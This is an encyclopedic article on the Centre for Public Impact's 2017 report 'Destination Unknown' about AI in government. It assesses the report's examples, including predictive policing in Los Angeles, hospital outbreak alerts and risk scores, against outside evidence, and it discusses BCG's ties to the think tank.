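# "Destination Unknown": the Centre for Public Impact's 2017 report on artificial intelligence in government

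## The report, its publisher and its purpose

*Destination Unknown: Exploring the impact of Artificial Intelligence on Government* is a working paper about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for public bodies and what might go wrong. The Centre for Public Impact (CPI), a think tank founded by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), published it in September 2017. Joel Tito, who managed CPI's programme on AI and the Future of Government, wrote it for government officials who were new to the technology.

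The Centre for Public Impact (CPI) published *Destination unknown* in 2017. According to its summary page, the paper first describes four capabilities of AI that governments can use: predictive analysis (estimating likely events from past records), detection (picking out unusual or important cases), computer vision (extracting information from images) and natural language processing (handling written or spoken language). It then covers the legal, technical and staffing obstacles to wider use, and three risks: governments that lag behind other organisations may lose legitimacy, CPI's word for deep public support; governments may misuse AI; and AI may change the character of government itself. It ends by advising governments to define their needs, build capacity and adapt their structures. In June 2023 CPI added a notice that parts of the paper no longer represent its position.

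The summary page names no author. The attribution to Tito relies on GovInsider's *Three fields where AI is improving government*, an interview in which the news site quotes from his "new report on the impact of AI". The summary gives the paper's structure but almost none of its evidence. The interview has more examples, but only two short passages in it, on disease outbreaks and on social media, are quotations from the report. The rest is mostly Tito in conversation, so its examples may not appear in the paper. The interview was also publicity at least as much as journalism, since GovInsider ran it under the byline "By Centre for Public Impact" and it ends with an invitation to sign up for CPI's weekly updates.

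Tito came to the subject through the courts. According to his profile, the Centre for Public Impact's *Joel Tito*, he is a qualified lawyer who worked at the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, and advised officials and judicial officers on large digital court projects. CPI also credits him with an article on legal costs, the Centre for Public Impact's *How AI can improve access to justice*. In it, he distinguishes questions that a machine could plainly settle, such as liability for speeding, from those that depend on words like "reasonableness", where the law allows more than one answer. He leaves open whether software could handle the second kind, and asks whether automated law would keep pace with changing social values, as judges do when they decide cases without clear precedents.

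### CPI and the Boston Consulting Group

BCG is a management consultancy whose clients include governments. Consultancy.uk's *BCG launches not-for-profit Centre for Public Impact* (2015) reported the think tank's founding in July 2015. In the Centre for Public Impact's *our relationship with BCG*, Vincent Chin, a senior partner in BCG's public-sector practice, says that BCG founded it because the firm's consultants kept seeing "slippage" between what policies aimed at and what citizens got, and BCG believed that it and others could help close the gap.

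Descriptions of CPI's tie to the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) have changed over the years. An early World Economic Forum profile of CPI's executive director, *Adrian Brown*, calls CPI "a new not-for-profit foundation of The Boston Consulting Group". CPI now describes itself as an "independent registered charity", but acknowledges on the same page that BCG still gives it a grant, that senior BCG staff sit on its board of trustees, and that the two collaborate on some programmes.

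CPI's trustees treat its independence from BCG as something they have to demonstrate. Centre for Public Impact Europe's *Trustees' Report and Audited Financial Statements* (2024) lists two high risks to the charity, missing its funding targets and failing to show an "arm's length relationship" with BCG. The safeguards include written contracts for joint work and consultation with trustees who have no connection to the firm. They also include BCG's preferential rates for subcontracted work, which seem a better sign of closeness than of distance. In the same year, BCG led two EU-funded programmes in partnership with the charity. The accounts cover a British subsidiary that did not exist before 2020, so they do not show how much BCG money or influence was behind the 2017 paper.

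BCG's role matters when reading the paper because the firm had an interest in its conclusions. BCG advises governments on technology, so it gains when officials conclude that they must adopt it, and its people were making that case in public. Philip Evans, a senior advisor at the firm, wrote in the Centre for Public Impact's *March of the machines* (2016) that governments could "get on board or be left behind". Evan Stubbs, a BCG associate director, said in the Centre's *12 Top Tips* that no government would be able to evade the "AI revolution". Miguel Carrasco, also of BCG, spoke to senior officials about AI at a summit described in the Global Government Forum's *The promise and risks of artificial intelligence* (2018). The paper also advises governments to define needs, build capacity and adapt structures, which is the kind of work that consultancies sell.

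None of this is evidence that BCG steered the text. Tito warned about prejudice in data, and the *12 Top Tips* included critics of government algorithms. But CPI's tie to BCG is a reason to check the claimed benefits against sources outside CPI. It is also a reason to examine closely the first risk in the paper, that governments could lose legitimacy if they adopt AI slowly, because a government with that fear is a likely buyer of advice on adopting AI quickly.

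### Origins in CPI's articles and speeches

CPI had been publishing on AI for well over a year before "Destination Unknown" came out. In the Centre for Public Impact's *Approaching the reality of the silicon state*, Adrian Brown disputed the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that central planners could never gather enough information to make sensible decisions. Brown argued that large datasets and learning software had removed this limit. He pointed to American property companies that set rents centrally with software and consistently did better than those that left the decision to local managers. If that held for public services, the case for devolving and privatising them would weaken. The argument first appeared in October 2015 in *Advances in cognitive computing are challenging the traditional logic of devolution*, on the website of the RSA, a London charity.

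The comparison with rents has a weak point, because a property company knows what it wants from its software and a government may not. More information does not help a planner who has yet to decide what counts as success. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a contributor to CPI's own series, observed in the *12 Top Tips* that a company generally uses an algorithm to raise its profit, whereas with government it is "not clear at all what it is optimising to".

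By early 2017 CPI had narrowed its interest to a single question, which it thought others had neglected. The American and British governments had both published reports on AI in late 2016, and the Centre for Public Impact's *The six things you need to know* complained that both paid "scant attention" to how AI would change government itself. The article offered six predictions:

- Policymakers would argue about values and goals and leave the choice of means to algorithms.
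- Government employment would fall sharply. (In the rich countries of the OECD, government accounted for about a fifth of the workforce.)
- Departments would give way to teams built around problems.
- Data would move to the centre, though local bodies could still take decisions.
- The state would take back some privatised services, such as rail, because a single provider with AI might outperform the market.
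- Policy would adjust to citizens' preferences almost in real time.

CPI introduced the list as ways in which AI might change how governments "look, think and act". *Destination Unknown* uses the same words in its summary to describe the third of its three risks, treating the change as a worry, whereas the article had forecast it confidently.

Danny Buerkli of CPI gave the fullest early version of the argument in a speech to a World Economic Forum youth network just before the 2017 Davos meeting. CPI published the text as *How artificial intelligence will change the future of government* (2017) and a shorter version as *Government and the approaching AI horizon*. Buerkli said that public debate focused on jobs and on how to regulate technologies such as self-driving cars, while "surprisingly little effort" had gone into understanding how AI would affect government. He proposed to study this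 by dividing government into operations, service delivery and policymaking.

Buerkli expected government operations to inherit whatever the private sector automated, because running a school's payroll is no different from running a grocery chain's. For service delivery, he described a job counsellor who checks whether a client qualifies for benefits, assesses their work history and picks a suitable training course. He said an AI system, perhaps working with a counsellor, would do this better than a human, but he cited no trial in which one had. His example for policymaking was office work rather than deciding what a government should do. Japan's economy ministry was about to introduce a system to help civil servants draft answers to questions from elected representatives. This would save time, and Buerkli had met a London finance director who spent 60% of some days on such answers.

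Buerkli drew his strongest conclusion from the service examples, that governments have a "moral obligation" to make full use of AI if it offers a way to provide better services. Whether it does has to be judged for each service, and the speech gave little evidence on this. Buerkli also told his audience that most of the remaining work concerned legitimacy, because algorithms take on the biases of the people who build them. He pointed out that a state can jail a grossly negligent caseworker but not an algorithm, and he warned that AI would give governments "terrifying new ways to coerce".

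CPI's summary of the paper covers two of Buerkli's three concerns, the outcomes of government and policymaking, but organises them by what the technology can do rather than by what government does.

### What "AI" meant in 2017

Even specialists found the term "artificial intelligence" hard to define. In the Centre for Public Impact's *Mapping the future* (2017), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of an AI policy group at Harvard, called the notion "very ambiguous" and said that the new abundance of data was the real driver of its rise. *Courting change*, the Centre's article on judges, gives its most practical definition, describing AI as machines that do more than follow very specific instructions and can identify patterns, evaluate data and learn from new information.

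In practice this meant machine learning, which builds a program by fitting it to past examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. Evans explained in *March of the machines* that programmers had once tried to work out how people reason and to write that reasoning into code. The newer methods instead search statistically for regularities in the answers that people have already given.

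Tito gave GovInsider a convenient example, predicting how long a patient will need to stay in hospital. Doctors estimate this from the patient's profile. To do it by machine learning, a hospital would collect the records of patients who have already gone home. Each record holds some facts known at admission, such as age and diagnosis, together with the number of days the patient stayed. In a very simple version the program is a formula:

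predicted stay in days = a + b × age + c × (1 for a broken hip, 0 otherwise)

At the start, a, b and c are arbitrary numbers. For every past patient, the computer squares the difference between the formula's prediction and the true stay. Training adjusts a, b and c until the sum of these squares is as small as possible. If training gave a = 1, b = 0.05 and c = 4 (invented figures), the formula would predict a stay of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 days for an 80-year-old with a broken hip. Staff check the formula on records kept out of the training, and if it does well enough, they use it for new arrivals. Working systems use far more facts and more flexible formulas, but the procedure is much the same.

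Such a program does only one job, so a hospital that also wanted software to read scans would need a second system and a second set of training data. The program's predictions also reflect whatever shaped the old records. If a hospital used to send some patients home early for lack of beds, the program will predict short stays for similar patients, whatever their medical needs. Tito raised the same problem in criminal justice, where an algorithm that learns from racially biased crime data will link crime to race.

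General-purpose language models, which can draft letters, summarise files and answer questions without separate training for each task, reached the public only in late 2022, with ChatGPT. An official reading the paper in 2017 would have had to imagine a separate project, with its own data, for nearly every use of AI. This helps to explain why CPI's contributors wrote so much about the records governments hold.

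### A rival account from Deloitte

CPI had a consultancy behind it, and another consultancy, Deloitte, also addressed officials on AI that year. In *AI-augmented government*, written for Deloitte, Eggers, Schatsky and Viechnicki estimated how much working time AI could free in the United States federal government. They broke federal jobs into tasks, using surveys of how long workers spend on each, and estimated how far automation could speed the tasks up. Low investment, which they assumed would make tasks 20% faster, would free 96.7 million hours a year, worth $3.3 billion. High investment, which they assumed would make tasks 200% faster, would free 1.2 billion hours a year, worth $41.1 billion.

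Federal employees work some 4.3 billion hours each year, so those figures come to about 2% and 28% of the total. The range is so wide because the result depends almost entirely on the assumed speed-up. The dollar figures add little information, since both are the hours multiplied by roughly $34. They are also hard to reconcile with another of the report's findings, that large job losses in government were unlikely in the near term. An employee who spends the freed hours on other work may serve the public better, but this does not reduce the wage bill.

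Deloitte's report also qualifies Buerkli's complaint about neglect, because it shows that consultancies were already estimating how AI might affect the government payroll. Eggers and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2016–17 survey of the British state by Deloitte's British firm, that automation could replace up to 861,000 public-sector jobs by 2030 and save some £17 billion a year in wages. CPI asked a wider question, which covered the quality of public services, policymaking and public support for government, and which was harder to answer with a figure. Deloitte's commercial interest was easier to see, because its report opens with an advertisement for the firm's own AI services, while CPI explains its link to BCG on a separate page of its website.

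## Four uses of AI and the evidence for them

The examples for the paper's four capabilities come from Tito's interview with GovInsider, where he linked hospital stays to predictive analysis and medical scans to computer vision. He did not assign the other examples to a capability, and some would fit two.

| Capability | Data in | What comes out | Who acts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
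| Predictive analysis | Past records of crimes, defendants or patients | A risk score or a ranked list | Patrol commanders, judges, ward managers | The records reflect past practice as well as real risk |
| Detection | A stream of new records, such as laboratory results | An alert when something looks unusual | Infection-control staff, fraud investigators | False alarms, missed cases, alerts that nobody follows up |
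| Computer vision | Images, with expert labels for training | A label or a marked area | Radiologists | Images that differ from the training set |
| Natural language processing | Posts, letters, speech | Topics, summaries, estimates of mood | Policy officials | Sarcasm, fake accounts, people who never post |

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

Tito told GovInsider that Los Angeles began a trial in some neighbourhoods in 2011. Relative to the rest of the city, he said, burglaries in those neighbourhoods fell by 27% in the first year and property theft by 19% in the second.

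Both numbers match results from Santa Cruz, another Californian city, and neither result involved comparison neighbourhoods. Government Technology's *Predictive Policing Project Reduces Crime in Santa Cruz, Calif* reported that burglaries in July 2011, the first month of a pilot there, were 27% lower than in July 2010. The magazine's *Predictive Policing a Success in Santa Cruz, Calif* reported that property theft fell 19% between the first half of 2011 and the first half of 2012. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2013) later presented the one-month figure as the result of the whole pilot phase. The early claim for Los Angeles was a 25% drop in burglaries in one precinct, according to Government Technology's *Los Angeles Police Getting Results from Crime-Predicting Software*. Tito, or a source he relied on, probably confused the two cities.

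The Santa Cruz figures are weak evidence. Popular Science's *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011) reports that property crime there rose 25% in the first half of 2011, and the Santa Cruz Police Department's *Predictive Policing 5 Month Overview* (2011) acknowledges that burglaries had been on pace for a record. Crime tends to fall after such a peak whatever the police do. The City of Santa Cruz's *Predictive Policing* page reports that burglaries over the pilot's full six months were 11% lower than in the previous half-year but only 4% lower than in the same months of 2010.

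Even a true relative fall of 27% would not have proved that the software prevented crime. If two neighbourhoods each had 100 burglaries a year, and the number fell to 66 where police used the software and to 90 where they did not, the first would end up 27% below the second. A citywide decline could not fully explain that gap, but the police may have sent more officers to the test area, burglars may have moved a few streets away, or the difference may be luck. Random assignment deals with some of these possibilities, and Los Angeles did run a randomised trial.

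Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm that treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the chance of aftershocks nearby. It divides the city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculates for each:

expected crime rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. The software estimated all three from a year of police records and marked the 20 squares with the highest rates.

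Between November 2011 and January 2013, the algorithm and a crime analyst each drew up a map of 20 squares for every shift in three police divisions. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random each day. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. They were told to spend spare time in the marked squares and to police them as they saw fit. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles over 510 days.

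The algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did. Its squares contained 4.2% of the crimes on the days when officers used them, against 2.2% for the analysts' squares. Whether it reduced crime is much less clear. Mohler and colleagues reported a 7.4% reduction, which later accounts often quote, but this compares an average amount of patrolling in the algorithm's squares with none. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, describes it instead as a comparison with the analysts' patrols. The paper's own counts suggest that the difference between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days was tiny. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day respectively.

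The 7.4% figure also depends on patrol time, which was not randomised. Mohler and colleagues estimated the figure from how much lower crime tended to be on days when officers spent longer in the squares. But officers went there when they had time to spare, and they had less spare time on days with many calls. Busy days would therefore have more crime and less patrolling even if the patrols deterred no one. The estimated effect per 1,000 minutes of patrol was a reduction of about one crime with the algorithm and half a crime with the analysts, a difference well within the margin of error.

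All seven authors had some stake in the result. Two had founded PredPol, which sold the algorithm; three sat on its advisory board; and two worked for the police forces that took part. RAND, an outside research organisation, evaluated a randomised experiment with a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, and published its findings as *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*. A table in ITU's *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities* shows no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the experimental districts than in the others.

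After CPI's paper, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published the first official review in the city, *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The office could not establish whether PredPol reduced crime. Recorded patrol time in the squares rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018 and vehicle crime fell by 3%, but the records were unreliable. One tracking system showed 3,877 hours of patrols in the Devonshire area in 2018, and another showed 901. About 74% of the visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so most officers were probably driving past. The two squares where officers spent the most time contained police buildings.

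The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. BuzzFeed News quoted a memo in which the police chief attributed the decision to the city's finances during the pandemic rather than to activists' objections. The Inspector General had found a year earlier that the department was getting the software free, so this explanation is hard to assess without knowing whether the company had begun to charge. The best-known American test of predictive policing ended without good evidence that the software had cut crime.

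### How patrols can confirm their own records

Tito's "big caveat" is that crime data contains prejudice. This prejudice can grow when police act on an algorithm's predictions, because their patrols also produce the next set of crime data.

Suppose that districts A and B have the same amount of drug dealing, and that ten patrols in either district lead to one arrest. Because of past habits, the police have 60 arrests on record in A and 40 in B. If they divide the next 100 patrols in the same proportion, they make six new arrests in A and four in B. The totals are now 66 and 44, still a 60–40 split, which seems to confirm that A has more crime. If they instead send all 100 patrols to the district with more arrests on record, they make ten arrests in A and none in B. The totals become 70 and 40, then 80 and 40 after another round, although both districts still have the same amount of drug dealing.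 Dividing arrests by patrols would reveal the error, because the rate is one in ten in both districts.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a more general result using a standard urn model from probability theory. The urn holds red and black balls representing recorded crimes in two districts. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district, adding another ball of that colour if a crime turns up. When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run mix depends on the starting balls and on chance, so the police never learn that the districts are alike. When a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second.

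Residents' crime reports weaken this loop because they reach the police regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports do not remove the loop, but that suitable corrections to the data can. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that the earthquake comparison fails here because seismographs are everywhere and register tremors wherever they occur, while police have no equivalent for drug dealing.

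This argument applies only in part to Los Angeles. PredPol's co-founder Jeff Brantingham told MeriTalk that the company used reported crimes and did not track drug offences, because officers decide whether to record them. Victims have good reason to report a stolen car even if no patrol is near. But the company had previously predicted drug crime too, according to a list quoted in Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013).

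The best-known evidence of bias in predictive policing concerns drug crime. In a simulation recounted by The Markup (2021), the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland into PredPol's published algorithm. It would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar drug use among people of all races. The simulation does not show what Oakland's police actually did.

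The evidence from Los Angeles is mixed. The Markup's investigation *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the neighbourhoods where PredPol recommended the most police time were disproportionately poor and more Latino than the city as a whole. That could reflect biased records, more vehicle crime in those places, or both. According to the Inspector General's summary, a study by Brantingham and others of arrests during the trial found no significant difference in the share of minority people arrested. Both of PredPol's founders co-wrote the study. A later simulation with real crime data from Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), found that bias grew in most scenarios but not all, depending on how the pattern of crime changed.

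Tito's remedy was transparency about training data and officials who understand AI and numbers. Transparency would show whether the records are arrests, calls or reported crimes, which matters because each produces different predictions, as speakers noted at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). But publishing the arrests in districts A and B would not correct the data. The police would also have to publish where they patrolled, and someone would have to adjust the arrest figures for those patrols. Leaving race out of the data would not solve the problem either. PredPol left it out, and its predictions still fell unevenly because neighbourhoods differ in who lives there.

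### Risk scores in Pennsylvania's courts

Tito's other public-safety example was Pennsylvania, which was drafting a plan to let judges use risk scores in sentencing. A risk-scoring algorithm compares facts about a defendant, such as age and previous convictions, with the records of past offenders to estimate how likely the defendant is to offend again. Tito said a University of Pennsylvania study had found the algorithm more accurate than "conventional modelling approaches".

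He does not name the study in the interview, and he describes a comparison between two kinds of statistics. That comparison does not show that the algorithm predicts better than judges do, or that judges who see the score pass better sentences. Testing the second claim would require comparing cases decided with and without the score. Ensign and colleagues also point out that a version of the patrol problem may affect these tools. Courts learn whether people reoffend only after releasing them, so they never find out whether the tool was wrong about those they kept in prison.

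### Detecting outbreaks in hospitals

For detection, Tito's main example was software that warns hospitals of outbreaks. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had tested it in a number of hospitals, and GovInsider reported that using it throughout the NHS could save up to £38.5 million a year. That figure is projected from a few hospitals to all of them, and the interview gives neither its source nor its method. Hospital infections cost the NHS an estimated £2.7 billion a year, according to the NIHR's *Innovate UK awards over 300k Smart Grant to Exeter HealthTech Research Centre*, so the projected saving would be modest, at about 1.4% of that cost.

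GovInsider also credited DARPA, the American defence research agency, with the finding that responding even two days sooner can reduce deaths "by six times", presumably to a sixth, but it named no study. The figure may come from DARPA's work on biological attacks. eWeek reported on a programme that the agency announced in December 2000, citing an earlier study on detecting a terrorist attack with a pathogen several days sooner than ordinary health surveillance would. After an anthrax attack, antibiotics work best on people who do not yet have symptoms, so starting treatment two days sooner could save many lives. If the figure comes from such a scenario, it is a poor guide to outbreaks on an ordinary ward.

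Better evidence on hospital alerts has appeared since the report. HCA Florida Healthcare's *HCA Healthcare partners on clinical trial to rapidly respond to hospital outbreaks* describes a trial of alert software in which HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, took part. The software checked laboratory cultures for more than 100 species of bacteria and fungi. When a species appeared more often than expected from past experience, the software alerted staff, who followed a set procedure to prevent further cases.

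Before the pandemic, additional cases fell by 64% relative to hospitals without the software, although the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been close to zero. During the pandemic there was no clear difference, and the trial's overall conclusion was that the system had not reduced the size of outbreaks in those conditions. The contrast may be because alerts only help if staff have time to act on them, but the result does not prove this.

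A hospital in Pittsburgh had more success with a system that also reads the genomes of bacteria, which shows whether two patients have the same strain. *Genomic Surveillance for Enhanced Healthcare Outbreak Detection and Control* estimated that the system averted 62 infections in two years and saved a net $695,706. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Pitt-Developed Outbreak Detection System Saves Lives* reports that it also prevented five deaths. The researchers modelled what would have happened without the system, so these estimates are less reliable than a comparison with other hospitals would be. Together the two studies make Tito's claim about faster detection plausible, but they do not support a specific savings figure for a whole health service.

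Patient Safety Learning's *NHS signs nationwide £20m deal for 'electronic infection control' systems* reports that the NHS has since signed a £20 million national deal for infection-control software. Governments also use detection outside hospitals. Margetts (2022) describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission trains software on past company filings to find firms that may be manipulating their reported earnings.

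### Reading scans and social media

Tito's example of computer vision was radiology. He suggested, without citing a study, that a trained program could mark possible cancers faster than a radiologist, who could "see what the system flags" and check it afterwards. CPI had made a bolder claim in 2016, when Philip Evans wrote in *March of the machines* that computers could tag images more accurately than people. However, tags on everyday photographs are easier to verify than a diagnosis.

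The risk in the arrangement Tito described depends on who reads the scans that the software doesn't flag. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 10,000 have cancer, and that the software flags 90% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy scans (invented figures). It flags 54 people with cancer and 497 without. A radiologist can dismiss most of the false alarms, but if nobody reads the unflagged scans, six cancers go undetected. If radiologists read every scan, they catch some of the six but save less time. A useful trial would therefore count missed cancers and false alarms as well as hours saved.

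"Destination Unknown" suggests that AI, through natural language processing, can use social media "to identify problems and gauge public sentiment". Tito thought this would save governments some of the cost of keeping local officials in the field. GovInsider cited Jakarta, which used social media data to track traffic jams, and Singapore, whose Risk and Horizon Scanning tool searched large amounts of data for possible threats. Singapore's tool could equally count as an example of detection.

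Neither example came with a result. Judging Jakarta's system would require knowing how many jams it found before the police or road sensors did. Online posts have a similar weakness to crime records, because they show where people post as well as where the problems are. If one driver in 50 complains online in a rich district and one in 500 in a poor one, the same jam produces ten times as many posts in the rich district. Traffic officials can check the posts against actual traffic, but officials who use posts to learn what the public thinks can't check them without also running a proper survey, so that use is harder to test.

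### After general-purpose models

General-purpose models have made separate projects unnecessary for many of these uses. An official who wants to find complaints about potholes in a city's mail can give such a model written instructions instead of first collecting thousands of labelled examples. The same model can describe a photograph of the pothole, so computer vision and natural language processing are now largely a matter of giving the same system different inputs.

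Predictive analysis and detection have changed less, because they depend on facts that only an institution's records contain. A general-purpose model can write the code for predicting hospital stays, but the predictions still require the hospital's data. Drug deals that went unseen in a district without patrols are missing from police records, so a model cannot count them. Offices still need cases with known answers to check a model's output, and a weakness in one widely used model can affect many services at once.

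Categories based on government tasks have therefore aged better than those based on technique. Margetts's *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* uses detection, prediction and data-driven decision-making, which keeps two of the four categories in "Destination Unknown" and drops the two that describe kinds of input. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* groups the opportunities by aim: productivity, responsiveness and accountability.

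## Obstacles, risks and recommendations

The Centre for Public Impact's summary of "Destination Unknown" lists legal, technical and "human resource" challenges as obstacles to wider use of AI in government. For example, a program that predicts hospital stays is no use to a hospital that cannot legally share its records, cannot extract them from an old computer system, or has nobody to check the predictions. The summary refers to deploying AI "in the private sector", but "private" is probably a slip for "public", since the sentence is about government.

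### How the obstacles stop projects

The main recent study of these obstacles is *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2025), an analysis of 200 uses of AI across 11 areas of government. According to its chapter on obstacles, *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, legal trouble often comes from uncertainty rather than a ban. Officials who award contracts are often unsure whether they may use AI to do so, and they fear that losing bidders will challenge the result. Continuing without AI avoids that risk, so the project never starts. Other rules stop one agency from using another's records, and approval to share them can take months.

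Technical obstacles often begin with the records. Some exist only on paper, especially in courts, and others are incomplete or mistyped. Staff can clean a few thousand records by hand for a small pilot, but they can't do that for a whole country. Old computer systems may also be unable to exchange data with new ones. Hoskins (2025), in *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, reports that an estimated 28% of British government systems depend on unacceptably outdated technology, and that the police still run a national computer system from 1974.

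A department without specialists cannot build a system or judge one that a company offers. It can hire contractors, but the OECD reports that they can cost three to four times as much per person as employees, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Specialists' status matters as well as their pay. In the Centre for Public Impact's *12 Top Tips*, Mike Bracken, a former head of Britain's Government Digital Service, said AI would require data scientists "on an equal level with the policymaking class". He thought the permanent secretaries who run British departments were "almost entirely dead set against such reforms".

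The summary's list leaves out cost. In a British survey cited by the OECD, 67% of officials named cost as an obstacle and 63% named skills. Pilots can be cheap. The OECD estimates that licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant would cost about $1.37 million for 7,600 staff over six months, at $30 per person per month. An Australian trial was that size. The Australian Treasury calculated that a licence would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes of a mid-level employee's week for more valuable work. Custom-built systems are harder to price, and tax authorities told the OECD that costs can rise steeply when they extend a pilot to a whole organisation.

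Tito named caution as another obstacle in *Rising to the challenge* (2017), a Centre for Public Impact article from the same month as the paper. He wrote that a company loses money when a risk fails, whereas a government's failure can disrupt services such as ambulances. The OECD agrees that fear of failure slows adoption, and criticises governments for treating most AI projects as if they were dangerous.

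### Falling behind and losing support

According to the summary, governments may lose legitimacy if they "continue to fall behind other organisations" in using AI. The reasoning, given in Tito's article, is that support for government suffers when people see companies using AI to great effect while public services remain far worse than the technology allows. This would require AI to visibly improve private services, the same methods to work in public ones, and people to blame the government for the difference.

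The argument is weakest where it moves from poor services to AI. A claimant who resents waiting eight weeks for a payment would be just as pleased if the office sped up payments by hiring more caseworkers. Poor services therefore justify using AI only where it is the best way to improve them.

Others have since repeated the argument. eolas Magazine quotes an OECD warning that delay can "further erode trust in government", and *Governing with AI*, a 2026 policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, also says that a widening gap with the private sector would undermine public confidence. Neither measures trust. The OECD's discussion of inaction relies on a 2014 Stanford study, which blamed slow adoption for "unnecessary deaths and costs". Avoiding those harms is a good reason to adopt a system that works, but they are different from a loss of legitimacy.

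The OECD cites further evidence that failures damage trust. In some research, people lost confidence in AI after a single mistake but forgave similar mistakes by humans, and in other research the failure of one government system reduced confidence in others. A government that hurries to adopt AI to protect its legitimacy could therefore lose more of it than one that waits.

### Misuse and a changed state

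The paper's second risk, misuse, can be deliberate or accidental. Tito's article mentions both systems that perpetuate bias and "abuses of government power". Deliberate surveillance is already common. A Carnegie Endowment study cited by the OECD found that 97 of 179 countries were using AI to watch the public. Régis and colleagues give an example of accidental harm from Michigan, where a system falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Testing would reduce such errors, but it would not restrain a government that wants to watch its opponents, and might even help it do so.

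Tito also repeated Buerkli's point that a state cannot jail an algorithm, but the law can hold responsible the people who choose it, buy it and approve its use. The practical difficulty is dividing the blame among the supplier, the manager and the official who followed the advice. Régis and colleagues report that Spanish police followed an algorithm's risk score in 95% of cases of gender-based violence, although it was supposed to be one of several inputs. That figure alone doesn't prove that officers deferred too much, because the score may usually have been right. A better test is how often they overruled the score when it was wrong.

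The third risk is that AI may change how government "looks, thinks and acts". This could happen through policy that adjusts almost in real time, which the Centre for Public Impact had predicted earlier. Governments would combine public records with data bought from companies to build a detailed picture of each citizen's preferences. Tito told GovInsider that "the real power of AI is its unconstrained decision-making". The argument assumes that data about people shows what they want from government. But people change their minds when they hear other views, and they disagree about who should pay, so governments would still have to make a political choice even if they knew everyone's preferences perfectly.

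So far, AI has mostly changed office work. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports on a survey of 36 member countries, excluding Germany and the United States. The share of countries using AI in internal processes rose from 70% in 2023 to 86% in 2025, while the share using it in policymaking rose only from 33% to 36%. Much of the newer data is from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't cover the most recent models.

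### Whether to start now

The summary lists both the fear of falling behind, which is a reason for speed, and the fear of misuse, which is a reason for restraint, but does not rank them. Tito's article favours speed, arguing that this was "no time to press pause" and that governments should start using AI immediately, "particularly in policy areas where the risks to citizens are limited". Buerkli also leaned towards speed in his Centre for Public Impact speech. He conceded that "the jury is out" on whether AI would help citizens or coerce them, but hoped that a government without AI would one day seem as odd as one that insisted on typewriters and clay tablets.

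Starting with low-risk work is sound advice, and the OECD gives it too. Its example is the Finnish government's shared centre for finance and personnel, which began with simple software that follows fixed rules and later moved towards machine learning. But Tito's version leaves a large gap, because the word "particularly" does not exclude riskier work. His article's own examples of what AI could do were processing welfare claims and identifying children before they come to harm, and mistakes in either can be very serious.

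Low-risk projects also do little to reverse the loss of legitimacy that was given as the reason for moving quickly. If an office uses AI to summarise its own files, the public will hardly notice. Mistakes can hurt people in most of the services they do notice, such as benefits and policing.

### Define needs

The summary describes the first recommendation as "best practices for identifying departmental need". For example, a hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. Its clerks can enter 1,200 a week into the computer, but its caseworkers can decide only 900, so the backlog grows by 100 a week. AI software that doubled the clerks' speed would not slow this growth, because the caseworkers would still decide only 900 claims a week.

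To define its need, the office has to find out why decisions are slow. Suppose that 30% of claims arrive with a document missing and take twice as long to decide. If every claim arrived complete, the same caseworkers could decide 900 × 1.3 = 1,170 a week, and the backlog would shrink by 170 a week. A clearer form might achieve much of this without AI. If it didn't, software could check documents as claimants upload them.

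Hoskins warns that speeding up one step can make a service slower overall. If police use AI to write witness statements faster but the statements contain more errors, prosecutors and courts have to spend longer checking them.

Many governments still seem to start from the technology. Régis and colleagues say that projects driven more by the popularity of tools such as chatbots than by citizens' needs are "still a concern in 2026". Hoskins explains that politicians have an incentive to back such work because they get credit for announcing "shiny projects" and little for gradual improvements that nobody sees. According to ITS International, CPI returned to the subject in its 2018 report and warned against inventing a "pretend problem just to use AI".

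The figures on results are discouraging, though none of this evidence measures how many projects begin the wrong way. A British government review cited by the OECD found that only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits. In the OECD's 2026 survey, half of the countries said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings or efficiency, but only 28% had measured the impact of any use of AI. An office that has defined its need has something to measure, such as the number of complete claims.

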